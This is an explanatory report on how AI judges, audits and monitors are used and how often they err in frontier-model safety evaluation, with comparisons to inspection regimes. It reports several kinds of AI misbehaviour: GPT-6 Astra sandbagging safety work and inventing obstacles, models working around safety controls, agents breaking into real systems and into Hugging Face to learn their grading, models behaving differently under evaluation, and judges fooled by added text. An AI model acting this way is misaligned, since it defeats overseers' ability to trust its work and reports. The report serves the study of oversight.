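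The safety score a model gets from an AI judge depends on the grading rubric and on how the model is set up. In Anthropic's test of single harmful requests, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless response 94.7% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to name an injection dose but explained in detail how to inject more safely, and the grader marked this as harmful. Anthropic calls its grading deliberately conservative, which should produce more false alarms than misses. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time when developers used it without instructions, and 94% of the time on Anthropic's own website, where it gets extra safety instructions.

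### From a score to a release

Anthropic gives no pass mark for any of these rates. It released the model despite the 60% figure. Three weeks later it released another model, which refused malicious requests in agent tests less often than any other model compared, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic ran those tests without the safeguards it adds in production, so a low refusal rate isn't a sufficient reason to block a release, though it is hard to say what rate would be low enough to justify blocking one.

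Thresholds do exist for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's framework for these, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It crosses the second if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Three automated tests bear on the first threshold:

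| Test | Result that Anthropic considers notable | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens | Met for 1 of 10 |

The image questions are multiple choice, so a program can mark them against an answer key. The DNA test is harder to mark. Anthropic says the automatic scoring can reject valid approaches and accept designs that wouldn't work biologically, and plans to drop the test.

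Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the first threshold, so it applies extra safeguards. If a grading error there made the model look more dangerous than it is, the safeguards would inconvenience some users. An error at the second threshold would be more dangerous, because Anthropic decided that the model falls short of it, and a mistake would mean that the model had crossed it undetected.

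People do more of the work on that decision. Specialists tried to plan attacks with the model's help and scored that help from 0 to 4. None gave it a 4, which would have meant the help matched a world-leading expert's. Anthropic also compared the model with 57 human participants on an RNA design task. But human graders can be unreliable. Two chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it zero.

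People can also set aside a score that reaches a safety threshold. In a simulated influence campaign, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual refusals scored within the range associated with one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of real people. These objections are reasonable, but they would apply equally to a low score, so a company that discounts an alarming result for these reasons shouldn't rely on a reassuring one from the same test.

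People make the final decision. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave that decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. OpenAI's 2025 framework had an internal safety group make recommendations to the company's leadership. Google DeepMind's framework that year required a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that had reached a critical level of capability. Like the executives who certify trading limits, these people don't see most of the individual cases behind their decision.

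### Auditing long transcripts

A fixed set of questions can reveal only the problems its writers thought to test for, so developers also use one model to investigate another. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a short written instruction, such as to test whether a model will cover up fraud at a fictional company. An auditing model invents the setting, simulates the users and the results of any software tools, and changes its approach as the conversation develops. A judge model then scores the whole transcript on a list of behaviours, such as deception or cooperation with misuse, and researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

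This puts the judge on the third step of the ladder, because researchers are unlikely to open a transcript it has scored as harmless. The auditing model can also cause a miss by failing to create a situation in which the bad behaviour would appear.

Anthropic's system cards report results from an automated audit of this kind, in which Mythos 5.1 behaved slightly worse overall than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5. Such comparisons depend largely on the auditor and judge, because nobody could read enough transcripts to detect a slight difference.

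A model under audit may also realise that it is being tested. Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). It used tools that examine the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10 for whether awareness of a test had shaped the model's behaviour. The judge gave 43% of transcripts a score of 6 or more, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The LessWrong forum contributor cheema objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

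A strong objection is that the model might act differently with real users, so the audit could mislead even if the judge graded every transcript correctly. Inspectors of reactor parts don't have this problem, because a material can't recognize a test and change its behavior. Without an estimate of the effect, readers can't tell whether a good audit score reflects the model's general behavior or only its behavior when it suspects a test.

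### Screening live use

After a model is released, classifiers check conversations as they happen and block those that seem to involve topics such as biological weapons. Nobody reviews each decision, so the classifiers act with full autonomy, as a broker's automated order checks do.

Such a check can stop working without anyone noticing, as happened at Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's August 2026 Risk Report, which assesses the dangers from all its models. From May 2025 to April 2026, the biological filters did not run on platforms where contractors rate and test models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so no alert could reveal the gap. A disabled check at Citigroup had stayed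 hidden for the same reason.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 screen everything the contractors had typed:

| Stage | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate attempts to test the safeguards | 378 |
| Others, all read by staff | 62 |

Staff also read 30 of the 378, chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk. That conclusion depends on the transcripts Sonnet 5 didn't flag. The Next Web mentions no check of those, which places this case on the third step of the ladder.

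Reading a random sample of those transcripts would not have helped much. If one in a million contained serious misuse, staff would have to read about three million for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Hiding invented examples of misuse among the real transcripts, like the "Judas" tubes in nuclear plants, would be a better test.

In several cybersecurity tests, Claude models were connected to the internet by mistake and broke into real systems while treating their environment as a simulation. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three such incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and that the search missed some. Staff discovered this in August while gathering material for an outside evaluator, and the missing transcripts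 contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The first scan alone cleared the other 98% or so, which no model read. This is defensible for this question because a break-in over the internet would usually leave an address in the transcript. However, finding the four known incidents is weak evidence about unknown ones. Catching four out of four only supports a detection rate of at least about 47%, and whoever designed the search already knew what those four looked like.

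Anthropic also monitors its own staff's use of new models. It reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and that monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The figure includes only the cases the monitor caught. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the fact from controls that block an action. Monitoring after the fact can prompt a correction but can't stop the action.

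### Reviewing a written safety case

AI judges can also review the argument that a system is safe. Engineers call this structured argument a safety case, which is a type of assurance case. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A case for an air traffic control system can exceed 500 pages, so reviewers may be tempted to check the presentation and skim the reasoning.

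In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review assurance cases for a self-driving car's lane-keeping system, a pump that delivers painkillers and a messaging server. The models assessed whether each case's argument was understandable, followed the rules of the notation, said enough and could withstand criticism. The study used three styles of prompt and ran each combination five times, producing 960 reviews.

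The models gave similar average scores, around the middle of a five-point scale, but disagreed about individual cases. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement and about 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa can be low when most scores fall on neighbouring values, so these figures may exaggerate the disagreement, but they give no reason to think the models were applying a common standard.

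An expert then rated all the reviews. The models did much better with step-by-step instructions, and DeepSeek-R1 did best. It correctly identified that the pump's case gave no evidence for the claim that overdoses were prevented. However, every model sometimes missed unsupported claims, which are the main thing a safety reviewer needs to catch. Gemini made the opposite mistake in the pump's case when it reported two claims with the same label as unsupported, although one had evidence.

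Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed. Their evidence is limited, since one of the researchers did the rating and there was no answer key for counting misses. The models they tested are also well behind those of late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer clerical mistakes, but that wouldn't show that they can judge whether the evidence is strong enough. The models in the study also criticised cases for relying on documents the models hadn't received, which better access could fix.

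Anthropic tried giving a reviewer that access. Before publishing its August Risk Report, it let Claude Mythos 5 search internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft section on misalignment misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. According to The Next Web, Claude took 24 minutes. It began by pointing out that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and called the section candid and largely faithful. It also made three criticisms:

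- One part was more reassuring than the full record supported.
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked in.
- Anthropic had entirely removed an incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but said it would have needed more time to address the first two properly. The review was an independent second check, the first step on the ladder. Its criticisms are stronger evidence than its praise, because readers can look for the faults it lists and a biased reviewer would have had little reason to invent them. Readers have no way to check its statement that the rest was faithful, and a model that shared the faults of the models under assessment might have produced the same statement.

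### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the same report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. Their best guess in October was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

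They were much more critical of the argument, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Monitoring is one of the areas where Anthropic relies most on AI judges. If models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the safety case weakens with each more capable model unless the monitoring improves.

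The review relied entirely on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. METR's earlier test of Mythos 5.1 was less independent. METR (2026) says that it worked unpaid, mainly from information Anthropic supplied, and that Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

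More access seems to have made a difference. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not cross its threshold for risk from automated R&D, and cited METR's earlier test as consistent with this. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating research.

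These reviews can also change what a company publishes. METR reviewed the February 2026 report and in May issued an updated version of its review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's text (METR, 2026).

Outside reviewers use AI judges too. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, an AI review of the model's reasoning helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review also caught many cases of cheating. METR asked OpenAI to complete a checklist to make sure the results weren't misleading. Human review of a safety claim may therefore still depend on transcripts that only an AI has reviewed.

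### What the law requires

Until recently, outside review was mostly voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, can demand an external audit of the risk reports, but The Next Web found in August that it had not. Laws in three US states and the European Union now set some minimum requirements:

| | Safety framework | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers must publish one | No audit required, but developers must disclose how far third parties took part in assessments |
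| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers must publish one | The main duties are to publish the framework and report incidents |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and its code of practice | Developers that sign the code must write one and follow it | The code calls for independent external evaluators, with exceptions |

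The duties in the table fall on the developers of the most advanced models. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for the Californian and European rules, under which it hires outside evaluators and uses their findings in its launch decisions.

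Neither California's law nor the EU's AI Act specifies whether a machine may grade the tests or carry out the assessment. The AI Act requires model evaluations to use tools that reflect the state of the art, which does not rule out AI judges and might even favour them. A developer can therefore meet these rules with results that no person has checked case by case, provided it describes its methods accurately.

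Illinois will have to address the question more directly, because an audit is supposed to be independent of the company. An auditor there could hire its own experts and still have the developer's model read the transcripts, in which case most of the reading would not be independent.

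## How often AI judges are wrong, and whether their errors coincide

An auditor who lets an AI judge read most of the transcripts needs to know the judge's miss rate and false-alarm rate. Researchers estimate both by having people label a sample of replies and comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts. Published estimates vary widely, partly because the judges differ and partly because of how the researchers chose their samples.

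### Judges compared with human labels

*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour et al., 2025) tested four openly available models that classify replies as safe or unsafe. The test used 100 replies, half of them harmful according to a majority of three human annotators. WildGuard, the best of the four, missed one of the 50 harmful replies (2%), while ShieldGemma missed 25 (50%). Because the sample was small, WildGuard's true miss rate could be as high as about 9%.

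General-purpose models can do the same job if they have grading instructions. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini missed 13 of the 112 replies that people considered harmful (12%) and flagged one of the 88 harmless ones. In a set of 270 replies, the judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) missed about 13% of the harmful ones and flagged about 13% of the harmless ones. The paper reports these rates as 9.6% and 3.7% because it divides both error counts by all 270 replies.

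The sample overstates the share of harmful replies that GPT-4o-mini catches. The researchers chose 100 replies that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed, and 13 of the passed replies were harmful. In ordinary use, a judge passes most replies. If it flagged 100 replies out of 1,000 and the same proportions held, there would be 99 harmful replies among the flagged ones and 117 among the 900 it passed, so it would have missed more than half of the harmful replies. The harmful share of passed replies would probably be lower if the model writing them were well behaved, but a sample split evenly between flagged and passed replies can't show how much lower.

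The choice of sample can also make judges look worse than they are. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is an audit with 6,642 human labels on replies from models under deliberate attack. On a balanced subset, four judges did only slightly better on average than a coin toss. But people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals. The audit therefore provides little evidence about overall miss rates, though it does show that judges struggle to distinguish real from apparent harm in suspicious replies.

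This weakness distorts comparisons between attacks. Some attacks generate up to 10,000 replies to a request and are counted as successful if the judge flags any of them. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would raise about ten false alarms in 10,000 harmless replies. In one comparison, the attack with the highest apparent success rate had the lowest once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

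Judges also err in different directions. In the human rights benchmark *UDHRBench* (2026), Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed more violations than they wrongly flagged, while ChatGPT did the opposite. One judge's built-in safety filter blocked it from grading some replies, disproportionately the bad ones. Researchers should report these ungraded replies separately, as with the photographs that IDx-DR couldn't read.

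### Disagreement among the people

The human labels are also uncertain. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three annotators reviewed 76 replies that a judge had flagged. One annotator cleared five of them and another cleared 15, so between 7% and 20% of the flags were false alarms, depending on the annotator.

Defenders of AI judges often argue that the judges agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) supports this, with 86.7% agreement between judge and human and 88.9% between humans on 90 items. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), the judge did about as well as a single expert, which is still respectable. It matched the majority of three experts on 90% of 100 replies, while pairs of experts matched each other on 82%. The higher figure doesn't show that the judge did better than the experts, because a majority is steadier than any one of its members.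 If pairs agree 82% of the time, the average expert agrees with the majority, which includes that expert's own vote, 91% of the time.

Overall agreement also doesn't show whether a judge makes one kind of error more often than another. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a paper on counselling, a judge caught 91.5% to 95.2% of the replies that experts considered harmful, but Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.33 to 0.39. This suggests the judge was much worse at recognising harmless replies.

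Judges do best when they have something to compare a reply with. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 checked answers against a summary of the expected answer and matched two human annotators 95% to 96% of the time, though it returned no verdict on 5% of the full set. Deciding whether a reply would endanger a child is harder, and in *CAREBench* (2026) a panel of leading models reached a kappa of only 0.50 to 0.55 with people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.86 on harmful compliance in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), but it was compared with only one annotator, so how much a second would have disagreed is unknown.

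### Changes of style and wording

Eiras and colleagues then had another model rewrite the 100 replies in different styles while keeping their meaning. People who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels, so a reliable judge's verdicts should have stayed the same. The table shows the judges' results for the replies rewritten to read like stories.

| Judge | Misses, original | Misses, story style | False alarms, original | False alarms, story style |
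|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |

Three of the judges became more lenient, and LLaMA Guard became slightly stricter. Turning the replies into bullet points made little difference, but rewriting them in a news style doubled the HarmBench classifier's miss rate. Some additions meant to mislead the judge made WildGuard pass every harmful reply. A good score on ordinary replies is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will perform when a model or user tries to fool it.

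Some newer judges are harder to mislead. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) added short passages to 600 replies without changing the original text. Most of its eight judges barely changed their verdicts, and one model built for moderation was unaffected. But one addition reversed about a fifth of GPT-4o-mini's correct verdicts on harmful replies. Asking the same judge three times and taking the majority hardly helped, because it usually repeated the mistake. Stricter grading instructions reduced the reversals to under 2%.

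The eight judges all agreed on only 55.5% of the original replies, partly because one of them just searched for set phrases. Capable judges' verdicts also depend heavily on how their instructions are worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) gave one Claude Sonnet judge 12 versions of its instructions, and the measured rate of harmful replies moved by up to 24.2 percentage points. A developer who freezes a judge after testing it must therefore freeze its instructions too.

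### How an account of the work shifts the threshold

AI agents often hand over their work with an account of how they did it. One might expect a confident account to lull a judge into accepting bad work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested this on 19 tasks, using five models as overseers:

1. A user asks for a restaurant that meets several criteria, such as price, food and service.
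2. An assistant recommends either a suitable restaurant or one that fails exactly one criterion.
3. The overseer sees the recommendation and a set of customer reviews, which always include the one that exposes the error.
4. The overseer also sees one of four versions of the assistant's account: none, a short summary, a check of each criterion, or a check that adds a claim to have verified the criterion in question.
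5. The overseer accepts or rejects the recommendation.

Across 4,551 judgments, the overseers rejected 99.3% of bad recommendations when given no account and 100% when given the most detailed one. But their rejection rate for good recommendations also rose, from 39% to 60%.

Chen and colleagues explain this with two measures from signal detection theory. The first, *d′*, describes how well an overseer can tell good work from bad. The second, *c*, describes where it sets its threshold for rejecting:

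*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, and the researchers adjust rates close to 0% or 100%. A lower *c* means that the overseer rejects work more readily. As the accounts became more detailed, *d′* stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7 while *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58. The overseers could distinguish good work from bad about as well as before, but they rejected work more readily. Overall accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which on its own would have looked like a loss of ability.

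The effect was concentrated in three open-weight models. Qwen3-next-80b's false-alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of two Claude Opus models changed by about ten points. Many reviews didn't say which restaurant they were about, and adding that label reduced Qwen's rate to 65%. Qwen's stated confidence didn't help identify its errors, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected good work and 94.9 when it rightly accepted it.

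An overseer that rejects 96% of good work is hardly useful, even if it never misses an error, because people must then redo nearly all the checking. The experiment is less informative about missed errors because the errors in it were visible, whereas an agent that had done something harmful might leave the evidence out of its account.

### Why judges favour models like themselves

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers more highly than other judges rate them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found it in every judge in a study of medical answers. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the other judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8% of the bias, so the preference seems to depend more on the kind of answer than on the name of the model that wrote it.

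If so, using a different model as the judge may not be enough, because the two models may still think alike. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this likeness on multiple-choice questions with a score called CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is the level that two independent models with the same accuracies as the real pair would reach if they spread their wrong answers evenly. Two models that are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65%. If they agreed on 80%, their CAPA would be about 0.42.

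Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of those higher marks were deserved, because accurate models resemble accurate judges, but the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65 with accuracy held constant. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and the Llama model 51%.

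*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) shows that models often make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake, so judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it would have got wrong.

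These studies used questions with known answers. In safety grading, the equivalent error is failing to recognise a harmful reply that the tested model also fails to recognise as harmful, and the evidence is more mixed. *CAREBench* found no strong tendency for leading models to grade their own family's replies about child safety more leniently. Developers should therefore measure self-preference for each use instead of assuming it is always large.

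### Panels of judges

Developers sometimes take a vote among several judges, hoping that one will catch what another misses. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, their votes are worth roughly

*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

independent votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this formula to current models. The table shows their results on 300 pairs of replies from a safety dataset, where each judge had to pick the reply that the dataset marks as better.

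| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Worth in independent votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models, two sets of instructions each | 63% | 0.27 | 2.95 | 66.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 65% | 0.32 | 1.82 | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 71% | 0.60 | 1.37 | 68.0% |
| Six leading models and five small ones | 67% | 0.25 | 3.11 | 71.3% |

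The three strongest judges came from rival companies, but together they were worth fewer than one and a half independent votes, and their majority vote did slightly worse than their average member. On a general dataset they were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula for paired checkers, two judges that each miss 10% of harmful replies would both miss about 6.4% of them if their misses had a correlation of 0.6, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

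Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern even among models from different companies. So newer judges make fewer errors, but another new judge is less likely to catch the ones that remain.

However, wrong labels could explain part of the correlation. If a dataset's label is wrong, every judge that gets the case right appears to make the same error. If 4% of the labels were wrong and each judge independently erred on 4% of cases, the judges would appear to be 92% accurate with an error correlation of about 0.46, not far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured on the general dataset. They found that adding label errors hardly changed the correlation among the small models, but small models make so many real errors that a few apparent errors from wrong labels matter little. People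 could settle the question by rechecking the cases where all the leading models contradict the label.

Other studies also find that voting adds little. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) came from seven model families, but together they were worth two or three independent votes and did not meaningfully beat the best single judge. They were compared against an unusually solid reference of 100 human annotations per item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

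Choosing models for their differences helps a little. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared how 38 models write by testing how well their responses compress together. Groups of five chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Hossain and colleagues found that leading and small models shared few errors with each other, which is why the mixed panel did best on the safety pairs. On the general dataset, though, a panel of the three strongest judges did better than the mixed panel, 93.3% to 91.5%, because the small models added errors of their own.

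### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

A developer who knows a judge's error rates can correct the rate of harm that it reports. The judge flags some harmful replies correctly and some harmless ones by mistake:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

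Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt it to AI judges. Suppose that a judge flags 2% of replies and has a sensitivity of 80%. The estimate then depends heavily on its specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 1.3% |
| 98.5% | 0.6% |
| 98% | 0 |
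| 97% | Below zero, which is impossible |

At 98% specificity, false alarms alone would account for every flag. With a one-point uncertainty about specificity, the share of harmful replies could therefore be anywhere from zero to about one in 77.

This uncertainty remains even after people label a modest number of replies. Suppose that the judge flags 200 of 10,000 replies as harmful. To measure its errors, people label 600 other replies. The judge flags 80 of the 100 they label harmful and five of the 500 they label harmless. Under the method of Lee and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of harmful replies runs from zero to about 2.3%. With 5,000 harmless replies and the same error rates, the interval narrows to about 0.8% to 1.8%.

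Having people read the 200 flagged replies takes much less work, and when harm is rare, there is no good substitute for it. If 101 of the replies are harmful, the developer has confirmed a rate of at least 1%, and dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives an estimate of about 1.3%. Specificity no longer matters, because people have counted the false alarms directly.

Reviewing the flagged replies doesn't show how many harmful ones the judge missed, so its sensitivity must still be estimated from replies already known to be harmful. *Catching One in Five* (2026) points out that when a judge flags nothing, the correction can't put any limit on the true rate without human labels. The judge in that study recognised only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect.

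The correction also fails if the error rates come from an unrepresentative sample. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that this happens when the content in use is harder to judge than the validation set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the estimate becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 100%, as they would for the judges in the coin-toss audit. Because judges are more lenient with some models than others, Kim and colleagues recommend measuring the error rates separately for each pair of judge and tested model.

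### When the tested model responds to the test

These corrections apply only to the grading, so they can't help if the model behaves differently because it is being tested. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an AI judge flagged 43% of transcripts as showing behaviour shaped by awareness of a test. In the worst case, the model would never misbehave when it recognised a test and would misbehave at its usual rate when it didn't. An observed rate of 1% would then imply a true rate of 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. If the model recognised 95% of tests, the true rate would be 20%. This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to recognise every test. The true rate could be higher if the model most easily recognises the tests in which it would be most likely to misbehave. The judge's 43% figure is also subject to error.

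A model can also do poor work deliberately. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes this in GPT-6 Astra, which staff had seen abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as research to make models more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

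OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, and said an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, understandably, because weak work by a model that isn't trying looks much like the work of one that can't do better. OpenAI found the gap by comparing the same kind of work described in two ways, which no judge could do from a single transcript. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but the company did not find the exact cause.

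In tests of dangerous abilities, this kind of underperformance would produce a miss, because a model that held back could score below a threshold it was able to cross. The opposite error is also possible. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) on models that answer harmful requests with deliberately false text that sounds dangerous, which judges count as harmful.

Tested models may try to find out how they are graded. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation that August found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Evaluators therefore have to keep the grading instructions and code out of the tested model's reach. Tieman and Markou note that few of the agents refused to take part, and argue from this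 case that nearly identical agents can all fail in the same way.

OpenAI's result may also apply to judges, because grading another model for safety is itself safety work. A judge with doubts about that work might do it badly without disclosing it. This is only a conjecture, since OpenAI tested coding. A developer could easily test it by giving a judge the same known harmful replies twice, with the task described once as a safety evaluation and once as routine quality control, and comparing how many it misses each time.

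## What the inspection, medical and trading regimes have in common and where they differ

What users let an automated judge decide, and what happens after a mistake, determine whether missing one harmful reply in eight is good enough. Regulators and firms in nuclear inspection, medicine and trading have already had to settle such questions. The table compares the conditions they set.

| Case | Decision delegated | Test required | Error tolerated | Software | Route to a person | Checks in use | Who answers |
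|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam generator tubes | Passing sections that neither program flags | Industry database, then a site test | Up to 20% of flaws missed per category; false alarms not scored in the industry test | Second analyst approves rule changes | Flagged signals | Human review of flags; hidden test flaws suggested | Plant |
| Reactor heads (Ringhals) | Passing unflagged data | Blind test on specimens | No missed flaw | Frozen | Flagged areas | Full recheck at first | Plant |
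| Cervical smears (AutoPap) | Filing up to 25% of slides unread | Trial against ordinary screening | Judged against ordinary screening | Significant changes return to the FDA | All other slides | Recheck of the highest-ranked 15% | Laboratory |
| Skin lesions (DERM) | Discharging benign cases | Studies and NHS data | No fixed limit | Fixed | Other results and excluded patients | Second read at first; three years of evidence gathering | Hospital, for choosing to use it |
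| Diabetic eye disease (IDx-DR) | Referral or a 12-month all-clear | Trial with the maker locked out | Thresholds of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity | Significant changes return to the FDA | Positive and unreadable cases | Adverse event reports | Maker and clinic; split unsettled |
| Prescription renewals (Doctronic) | Renewing a prescription | 250 reviewed prescriptions per drug group | No pass mark | Regular updates proposed | Cases outside the guidelines | 5% to 10% sample, in the last phase | Company; named physician only in part |
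| Mammograms (MASAI) | Whether a second radiologist reads | Randomised trial | Up to 20% more interval cancers | One version | Every mammogram | Follow-up for later cancers | Radiologist |
| Trading orders | Releasing orders within limits | Yearly review; in Europe, also tests before use | Firm chooses the limits | Can change; Europe requires approval | Soft blocks | Live alerts | Firm |

### Seven recurring conditions

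Seven conditions recur in these cases, though no case fully meets them all.

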